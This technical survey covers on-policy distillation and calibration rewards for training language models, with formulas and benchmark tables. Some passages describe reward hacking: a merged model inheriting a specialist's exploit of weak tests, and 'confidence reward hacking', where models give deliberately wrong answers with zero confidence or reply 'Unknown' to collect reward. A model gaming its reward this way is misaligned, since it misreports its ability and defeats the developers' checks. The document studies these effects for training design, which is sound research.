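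The method also saves computation. The smaller model generates the responses, which is the slow step, and the teacher only needs one forward pass over each response. Training does not require complete responses, because the rewards for the first half of a solution do not depend on how it ends.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen Team, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already copied teachers' responses, and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions:

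| Qwen3-8B | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. Qwen Team members also argue that the teacher expanded the range of problems the student could solve, since pass@64 on AIME rose with distillation but not with reinforcement learning. This evidence is weak because each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the rise amounts to one more problem solved in each year, which could be luck.

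The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher. The team used its two largest models as teachers, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, and both had gone through reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore takes little compute for a company that already has a stronger model or can use someone else's. The developer of the strongest model in a field may have no such teacher, and someone has to run the reinforcement learning at least once.

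Thinking Machines obtained a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after learning to copy solutions to 400,000 problems. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimated that copying alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach the same score. That would take 9 times as much compute if the teacher's solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if they had to be generated. The estimate assumes that accuracy would keep rising at its earlier rate. They chose an 8-billion-parameter teacher over one with 32 billion because the student learned slightly more from it.

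### Where to spend scarce checked problems

In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers who have few problems with reliable answers use them to train the teacher rather than the small model they want to release. A strong teacher is more likely to find right answers that a reward can reinforce, and distillation can then pass the improved behaviour on to the small model.

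One experiment used a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion. Trained directly on the checked problems with GRPO, the student scored 75.9% on MATH and 19.8% on AIME 2024. It scored 79.3% and 25.2% when the teacher was trained on the problems first and then distilled into the student. Distilling the teacher without that training produced worse results than training the student directly. The teacher's reinforcement learning accounted for 7.8 points on MATH, more than either stage of distillation.

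The same order held for a Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and for a Qwen student on programming. Here the student benefits from the verifier without receiving its verdicts, because they have already changed the teacher's probabilities.

### When the teacher and the verifier disagree

Even a well-trained teacher can be wrong about a particular response. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam et al., 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The student may find a correct solution by a route the teacher would rarely take, in which case distillation makes that solution less likely. Or the student may make a plausible mistake that the teacher also tends to make. Because the teacher assigns the mistake a high probability, distillation doesn't discourage it and may reinforce it.

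In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's reward pointed against the verifier's verdict for 40% to 50% of the tokens throughout training. The verdict on a whole response is only a rough guide to any one token, so the teacher wasn't necessarily wrong about those tokens.

The most obvious way to combine the two signals is to add the losses:

L = L_distillation + λ L_GRPO

The developer has to guess or tune λ, the weight on the verifier's signal, and its value can determine whether a token becomes more or less likely. Suppose a token has a student probability of 0.6 and a teacher probability of 0.3, and occurs in one of two correct responses in a group of eight. Distillation contributes −0.69 and GRPO contributes +1.73λ. If λ is 0.2, the sum is −0.35 and the token becomes less likely. If λ is 0.6, the sum is +0.35 and it becomes more likely.

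In practice, adding the losses has achieved very little. Lin and colleagues found that it lowered the average score from 47.8 to 47.7 in one experiment and from 20.9 to 20.5 in another. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, measured gains of less than 0.1 points. They attribute this to the difference in detail between the signals. GRPO alone needs far more steps than distillation to reach the same accuracy, so it contributes little during a short distillation run.

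### Using the verdict as a gate

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a method called OPDVR, in which the verdict decides the direction of each update and the teacher decides its size. In a right response, a token can only become more likely, and in a wrong response it can only become less likely. The reward for each token is

right response: max(0, log(T / S))

wrong response: −max(0, log(S / T))

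If the teacher's reward has the wrong sign for the verdict, the formula replaces it with zero. Two tokens with opposite probabilities show the four possible cases:

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Response | Plain distillation | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Right | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Right | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Wrong | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Wrong | +0.69 | 0 |

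In the first row, plain distillation lowers the token's probability even though the response was correct. In the last row, it raises the probability of a token from a failed response. The gate prevents both changes. The method adds no parameter like λ that a developer must tune.

Using the gate means assuming that every token in a right response deserves support. But the response that counted 1 as a prime made a second mistake and still reached 77. A competent teacher would give the first mistake a low probability, so plain distillation would discourage it. The gate blocks this correction because the answer is right. If the verifier gave a false positive, the gate would likewise block all the teacher's corrections to a wrong solution.

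Lin and colleagues tested OPDVR on six mathematics benchmarks. In one experiment, the student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was the same model after training with GRPO. OPDVR raised the student's average from 42.0 to 49.1, compared with 47.8 for plain distillation and 50.4 for the teacher. In the other, a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 17.3 to 22.8, compared with 20.9 for plain distillation. On MATH-500, however, the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower with the gate (84.7) than without it (85.5).

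Most of the improvement therefore came from the teacher, and the verdicts added 1.3 to 1.9 points. A further test supports this. When the researchers reversed the gate so that it kept only the tokens on which the teacher and the verdict conflicted, the student's average still rose from 42.0 to 44.6. On average, the teacher's guidance was useful even when it went against the verdict, though less useful than the guidance that agreed with it.

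RG-OPD, a method from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, keeps or drops whole responses by comparing the total probability that the teacher and the student give each one. It keeps a correct response only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and an incorrect one only if the teacher gives it a lower probability. It then distils the kept responses in the ordinary way. Lin and colleagues object that dropping whole responses discards useful tokens.

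With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, RG-OPD averaged 46.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for plain distillation. When the models could write longer responses, the averages were 53.7 and 50.9. Both kinds of distillation made the student worse at following instructions, which the verdicts on mathematics and programming problems do not measure. On an instruction-following benchmark, the student scored 52.1 before distillation, 48.6 after RG-OPD and 46.3 after plain distillation.

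This gate's formula uses GRPO's advantage to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, and treats a response with zero advantage as incorrect. If every response in a group is correct, all their advantages are zero. The gate then allows distillation on the correct responses to which the teacher assigns lower probability, although it was meant to protect them from distillation.

Other methods use the verdict to decide where to apply the teacher's guidance. *DiffGate* (2026) adds it only on selected failed responses, where the student has the most to correct. This helps with groups in which every response fails, since they give GRPO no training signal. OPDVR does nearly the opposite, ignoring the teacher's guidance in failed responses when it would make particular text more likely.

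*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) also checks the teacher. The teacher first attempts each problem, and the same verifier marks its answers. The training program then decides, for each problem, whether the student should learn from the teacher or from the verifier alone. This guards against learning from a teacher that cannot solve the problem, but it requires the teacher to write full solutions, which on-policy distillation otherwise avoids.

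### Weighting the teacher by its agreement with the verifier

A gate treats a teacher the same whether it ranks the student's responses well or badly. In November 2026, Shi and colleagues introduced VOPD, which measures for each problem how well the teacher's preferences match the verifier's verdicts and adjusts the distillation strength accordingly.

To score a response, they compare the teacher's probability for it with that of a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the student from before training:

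D = log(T(response) / ref(response))

The score is high if the teacher finds the response much more likely than the untrained student does. The program then calculates the correlation c between these scores and the verdicts in the group. Suppose four responses receive the verdicts 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the teacher's scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores have one of √5 = 2.24, and their covariance is 1. The correlation is

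c = 1 / (0.5 × 2.24) = 0.89

The teacher ranks both right responses above both wrong ones, so the correlation is high. If the verdicts were 0, 0, 1 and 1, the correlation would be −0.89.

The student then aims for a distribution that lies slightly beyond the teacher or slightly short of it:

target ∝ T^(1 + λc) × ref^(−λc)

With λ = 0.25, the setting Shi and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.89 exaggerates the difference between the teacher and the reference model by 22%. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of 0.3 while the teacher gives it 0.6. The target for that token becomes 0.66, or 0.53 if the correlation is −0.89. In the second case, the student still moves towards the teacher, but not all the way.

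Because the correlation is a single number for the whole group, the program can apply it to every token the student might have chosen, including those it never sampled. So the verdicts on four responses affect the probabilities of many other tokens at each position. In practice, the program uses the student's 16 most likely tokens.

Shi and colleagues trained two students with the same teacher, a version of Qwen3-4B that had been through reinforcement learning, and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. ExOPD in the table is an earlier method that always goes beyond the teacher by a fixed amount, whatever the verdicts:

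| Method | 4-billion-parameter student | 1.7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.97 | 31.01 |
| Plain distillation | 64.71 | 50.88 |
| Plain distillation with GRPO's loss added | 64.75 | 50.97 |
| ExOPD | 65.25 | 52.34 |
| VOPD | 66.38 | 53.32 |

The larger student outscored the teacher's average of 64.16 even with plain distillation, so a teacher's accuracy does not strictly limit its student's. VOPD beat plain distillation by 1.7 and 2.4 points, but ExOPD achieved part of that gain without any verdicts, so the verdicts account for about 1 point in each case.

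The effect is small partly because the verdicts often don't distinguish between responses to the same problem. Each problem had four responses, and in about 65% of these groups all four received the same mark. The correlation is then undefined, and VOPD uses the same fixed amount as ExOPD, so the verdicts changed the training on only about a third of the problems. The average correlation was positive throughout training, but in a noticeable share of groups the teacher's ranking was unrelated or opposed to the verdicts.

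Some of the reported advantage may come from tuning. Shi and colleagues chose among five values of λ and reported their effects on AIME 2024 and 2025, which are also two of the eight test benchmarks. VOPD's lead over plain distillation on AIME 2025 shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8 at λ = 0.75. They did not compare VOPD with OPDVR, and the two papers' scores are not comparable because the teachers and training set-ups differ.

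VOPD also needs the teacher's token probabilities, as do the gates, but the companies behind closed models often do not release them. A developer who can get only finished texts from a teacher has to go back to copying the teacher's solutions.

### A model that teaches itself

Where no stronger teacher exists, the model can sometimes act as its own teacher after seeing extra information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The model first attempts a problem. A second copy of the model then receives the same problem together with feedback, such as an error message or a correct attempt from the same group, and computes its own probability for each token of the original attempt. The first copy, the student, learns to match these probabilities without seeing the feedback.

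In one example, the user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When this feedback is added to the prompt, the model gives a much lower probability to the part of the code that sets the upper limit, while the probability of the rest barely changes, so the penalty falls on the mistake even though nobody marked where it was.

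As in ordinary distillation, the reward for a token is the logarithm of a ratio, here the token's probability with the feedback divided by its probability without it. The verifier now returns words as well as a mark, so its output can carry much more than one bit. When a program crashes, for example, the feedback includes the type of error, the line where it happened and the input that caused it.

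Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO where the verifier returns only a mark, using correct attempts as feedback. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on science questions and software tool use. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's responses were less than a third as long on average. SDPO did best on chemistry, where one model reached 80.0% compared with 56.7% for GRPO, but it was about 3 points worse than GRPO on biology for both models.

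On programming contest problems with error messages, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The researchers trained and scored the models on the same 131 problems, using a random half of each problem's tests for training and the full set for scoring. The comparison is fair, but it measures how quickly a model masters a fixed set of problems, not how well it solves new ones.

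Both the feedback and the token-level detail contributed to the gain. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its rewards into one number per response, as in GRPO, but it did worse than the full method. Error messages alone gave 39.9% after 60 steps, correct attempts alone gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%.

SDPO can also learn before the model has solved a problem once, because a failed attempt still produces an error message. GRPO cannot start learning until one attempt succeeds. On very hard programming problems, which the untrained model solved in less than 3% of sets of 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

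SDPO depends on the model's ability to make sense of feedback. Its improvement over GRPO grew with model size, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model it did worse than GRPO. Adding GRPO's advantage term to SDPO's helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly harmed the 8-billion-parameter one. SDPO also inherits the verifier's errors. If a wrong attempt passes the check, the program shows it to the model as a correct solution, and the student learns to make its other attempts more like it.

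Even an accurate teacher does not guarantee steady progress. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that a step towards a better teacher can lower the student's average reward when reverse KL measures the distance. Their argument uses a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad response. These numbers illustrate it:

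| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 1% | 35% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.505 | 0.249 |

The teacher is much better than the student on average, but it hardly ever gives the mediocre response. The update quickly moves probability away from that response, mostly to the bad one, which the student already gives often. If the teacher stayed fixed, further steps would eventually raise the student's average to 0.505. In SDPO, however, the teacher normally changes along with the student, so a temporary drop in the student's average could also make the teacher worse.

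Agrawal and colleagues instead minimize the divergence in the other direction, and they prove that this avoids the problem under certain assumptions. They also give earlier tokens credit for their effect on later ones, which SDPO ignores. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, their method generally did better than SDPO on science questions, and SDPO's results on biology declined after about 100 steps. Thinking Machines had found no practical benefit from counting the effect on later tokens, though it used a separate teacher and a different task.

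### When distillation stalls or collapses

Thinking Machines call the reward in on-policy distillation "unhackable", because a low divergence always means the teacher would probably have written something similar. A student cannot earn the reward by finding a phrase that a judge wrongly accepts. But matching the teacher token by token does not always lead to right answers, and training can fail even when the student has not exploited the reward.

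Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) studied two such failures in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*. In the first, a strong teacher transfers almost nothing. They trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each with two teachers. One was a model of the student's own size that had been through further reinforcement learning, and the other was a larger model from the student's family with higher benchmark scores. The students improved substantially with the same-size teachers but barely with the larger ones.

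The largest corrections from the reinforcement-trained teachers tended to fall on the openings of sentences and on tokens that steer the reasoning, such as a decision to check a result. Those from the larger teachers fell more often on technical content in the middle of sentences, such as digits and mathematical facts. Hong and colleagues attribute the stalling to the fact that some corrections barely change the student's parameters, and corrections at different positions can cancel each other out. A large disagreement between teacher and student therefore does not guarantee that the student will learn much.

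In the second failure, the student's text becomes incoherent. Each update changes the student's predictions in places the teacher has not graded. A weak student may learn to write "wait" as often as its teacher does without being able to identify the mistake it should point out next. Its responses then drift into text it cannot continue sensibly, and the teacher has to grade this text in the next round. The teacher's probabilities after several garbled sentences offer little guidance, so the student may not recover.

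To remedy this, Hong and colleagues tried first training the student to copy the teacher's solutions. This training sometimes hardly improved accuracy by itself, but after enough of it, on-policy distillation brought substantial gains on AIME problems, including in pass@k for up to 32 attempts. Without it, on-policy distillation could make the student worse. The Qwen Team, Thinking Machines, and Xu, Sang and colleagues also began with a copying stage.

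Students' responses can also become much longer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, the average response grew from about 1,600 tokens to over 6,700, both with and without the gate. In their other experiment, the length barely changed. The verdicts do not counteract this growth, because they do not depend on length.

### Training specialists and merging them

Large developers now use distillation to combine several models that have each learned from rewards. DeepSeek (2026) describes this for the DeepSeek-V4 family, whose largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming, software tool use and instruction following. It trained each specialist on examples from its field, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO. Rewards came from rules and tests where possible. For tasks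 that are hard to verify, a language model graded the responses using rubrics.

On-policy distillation then merged the specialists into one model. The final model wrote responses to prompts from all the fields, and more than ten teachers supplied the probabilities for it to match. The loss is a weighted sum of the divergences from the teachers:

L = w₁ KL(S‖T₁) + w₂ KL(S‖T₂) + …

The student is meant to learn mainly from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and from the programming specialist on programming problems. This distillation stage replaced a stage in which DeepSeek's previous model trained on all kinds of reward at once. DeepSeek says that such mixed training often makes a model worse at some tasks, as does averaging the specialists' parameters, and that distillation largely avoids this loss.

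DeepSeek also changed how it computes the divergence. Many developers estimate it from only the token that the student chose, as in the reward log(T / S). DeepSeek found that this estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000. Storing these probabilities for ten teachers would take too much memory, so the software saves a compact internal result from each teacher and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

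In this arrangement, only the specialists are trained with verifiers. The merging stage rewards the final model for agreeing with the specialists and does not check answers, so the model can learn a specialist's mistakes along with its skills. If the programming specialist had learned to exploit weak tests, for example, the final model would receive a high reward for each token of the exploit.

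## Can one reward train both accuracy and calibrated confidence?

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to express uncertainty. Researchers have therefore added a reward term that scores how well the model's stated confidence predicts whether the verifier will accept its answer. With a well-chosen term, the model earns the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true probability of being correct. Models trained this way are much better calibrated than those trained with ordinary RLVR, although some lose accuracy.

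### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly, so a guess earns 0.1 on average. Writing "I don't know" earns 0 because the verifier finds no match. A wrong answer also earns 0, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. If seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth guesses correctly, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention −0.38.

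According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models often stop refusing to answer after RLVR, and more strongly trained models attempt far more questions. Some of the extra answers are correct, and others are confident errors.

A developer can discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues with a confidence threshold t, in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 75%. But this sets one threshold for everybody, and a doctor may need a higher one than somebody doing a crossword. If the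 model states its confidence, each user can choose a threshold.

### Measuring calibration

If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.7, about 70 of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

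Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 45 are right. It gives another 40 with a confidence of 0.5, and 20 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.75, which is 0.15 below the confidence, and accuracy in the second bin equals the confidence, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A model that is right 65% of the time can get an ECE of 0 by stating a confidence of 0.65 for every answer, which doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 when the confidence is constant and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

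The Brier score, for which lower is better, depends on both accuracy and calibration. It is the average of (q − z)², where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### What ordinary RLVR does to confidence

RLVR's effect on expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the task. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLVR, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics benchmarks but rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on other subjects. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found that ECE fell on mathematics, from 0.34 to 0.32, and rose on other subjects, from 0.47 to 0.52.

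The improvement on mathematics came from accuracy rising towards a confidence that had been far too high from the start, not from the model becoming less confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98 during GRPO training, but the trained model solved only about 40% of the problems.

One cause of the loss of calibration is that a model earns the most reward by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that for some type of question, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that imitates the data gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, so sampling its answers earns an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Always answering A earns 0.7, but the model's probability for A is then 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives this explanation. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration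 Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning also produced much better calibration than GRPO, though GRPO gained more accuracy.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make this worse. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. GRPO made the models highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO, which lack this division, gave good calibration. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. The update pushes the prediction up when the event happens and down when it doesn't. Without the division, a prediction of 0.7 receives many small pushes up and fewer, larger pushes down, which balance. The division makes all the pushes about equally large, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the prediction drifts towards 1.

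### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

If the model gives its answer with confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer gets 0.91 and a wrong one gets −0.49. At a confidence of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1.

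If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true probability. That reward is p², which is 0.49 at p = 0.7, compared with 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.45 for claiming 0.5. Statisticians call a score proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average result.

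The reward also favours accuracy, because p² grows with p. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09, so the model does best by giving the answer more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favours both accuracy and calibrated confidence.

RLCR does not stop a model from guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.1 earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than the 0 for a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. But a user can see the low confidence and ignore the guess.

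RLCR's reward is exactly the average score under the threshold scheme when software draws the threshold t at random, with a density of 2(1 − t), and submits the model's answer only if q is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from constant offsets, every reward that encourages both honesty and accuracy is a weighted combination of such threshold scores.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

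Some proper scoring rules, including the widely used log loss, can favor wrong answers when combined with a reward for correctness. With log loss, a right answer given with confidence q earns 1 + log q, and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). If the model's best answer has probability p = 0.5 of being right and it reports that confidence honestly, it earns 0.5 + log 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. It would earn more, log 1 = 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

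Honest effort raises the expected reward only when p is above about 0.65. A larger bonus for right answers lowers this threshold but cannot remove it, because log q falls without limit as q approaches 0.

Tan and colleagues call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking. They show that a proper scoring reward avoids it if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. RLCR only just meets this condition, since both answers earn 0 at q = 0. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever p is below 0.5.

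They tested this by training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on a modified version of HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the source paragraphs. The table gives accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
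| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the doubled penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions, where an honest attempt is least likely to earn a reward. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, both the doubled penalty and log loss reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On an easier math set, the doubled penalty had almost no effect. Log loss did no visible harm at about a fifth of its usual weight.

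### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They tested each model on its own kind of task and on several unfamiliar datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
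|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: untrained model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: imitation, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

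RLCR greatly improved calibration on the training tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. It also halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar tasks, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large.

In the last row, the model first learned to imitate 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the analysis of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell below the untrained model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

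Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. A second Qwen model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, nearly as good as the full RLCR model. On mathematics it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. But it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, and using it requires running two large models.

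When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to an unfamiliar question, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that one response lists several answers, each with a confidence, such as tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. The first listed answer was right less often than ordinary RLCR's single answer on medical diagnosis (43% vs. 55%), but more often on short programming tasks (48% vs. 27%).

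### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Six groups have compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, and their results differ. They include the groups already mentioned and Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026).

| Study | Model | Test | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath, easy problems | 53.1% | 51.1% |
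| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Seven mathematics sets | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Eight mathematics sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics sets | 66.6% | 66.0% |
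| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics sets | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Six mathematics sets | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Most of the losses are under 3 points, and one study found a gain. The 7-point loss on AIME 2024 amounts to about two of its 30 problems. Fan and colleagues repeated each run three times, but the differences they found are still uncertain by over a point. The loss for the distilled Llama model is harder to attribute to chance, because it is averaged over six benchmarks.

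Asking a model to state its confidence may lower its accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the GRPO model averaged 57.4% accuracy when it had to state its confidence, but 60.4% when they read its confidence from its token probabilities instead.

The theorem identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, so a loss of accuracy is consistent with it. One obstacle is that every token in a solution receives the same reward. Two wrong solutions with stated confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 earn −0.01 and −0.81, so the update treats the first one's reasoning as much better, although both failed. A right answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns 0.19, only 0.20 more than a wrong one with the same confidence. Differences in confidence can therefore outweigh differences in correctness.

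Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy conflicts directly with training for calibration. Confident responses tend to be right more often, so an update that makes right responses more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering its confidence. Their calculation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but the update also raises accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

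The DCPO method gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness, while the confidence tokens receive an advantage based on the distance |q − target|. The target is a weighted average of the response's own mark and the group's mean mark. With equal weights and two right responses in a group of eight, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one.

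DCPO scored 41.6% on AIME 2024 and averaged 60.8% on the five benchmarks, with an average ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, the average accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's distance is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model cannot tell which attempts succeed, the equally weighted targets are about 0.85 for correct attempts and 0.35 for incorrect ones. Stating 0.85 gives an average distance of 0.15, while stating the true probability of 0.7 gives 0.21, so the reward favours overconfidence. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics runs, DCPO was more accurate than RLCR but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.217 compared with 0.159.

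Lee and Lee keep a single reward but ask the model for a second confidence, in its reasoning. Their method, RL-ARC, penalizes any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right and adds a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy lost with RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, reaching 56.5%, and over half of it on the distilled Llama model, reaching 56.7%. It also improved calibration.

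The verifier still checks only the answer, so RL-ARC does not establish that the reasoning is sound. A response with two mistakes that cancel out to give the correct answer, 77, earns the full reward if the model is certain of both its answer and its reasoning. The extra penalties also make it slightly more rewarding to understate confidence. This may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident.

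### Confidences that bunch together

Trained models tend to use only a few confidence values. Wang and colleagues found that three untrained models gave confidences below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model writes. If a model writes 0.2 once in 1,000 responses, about one in 125 groups of eight responses will contain that value.

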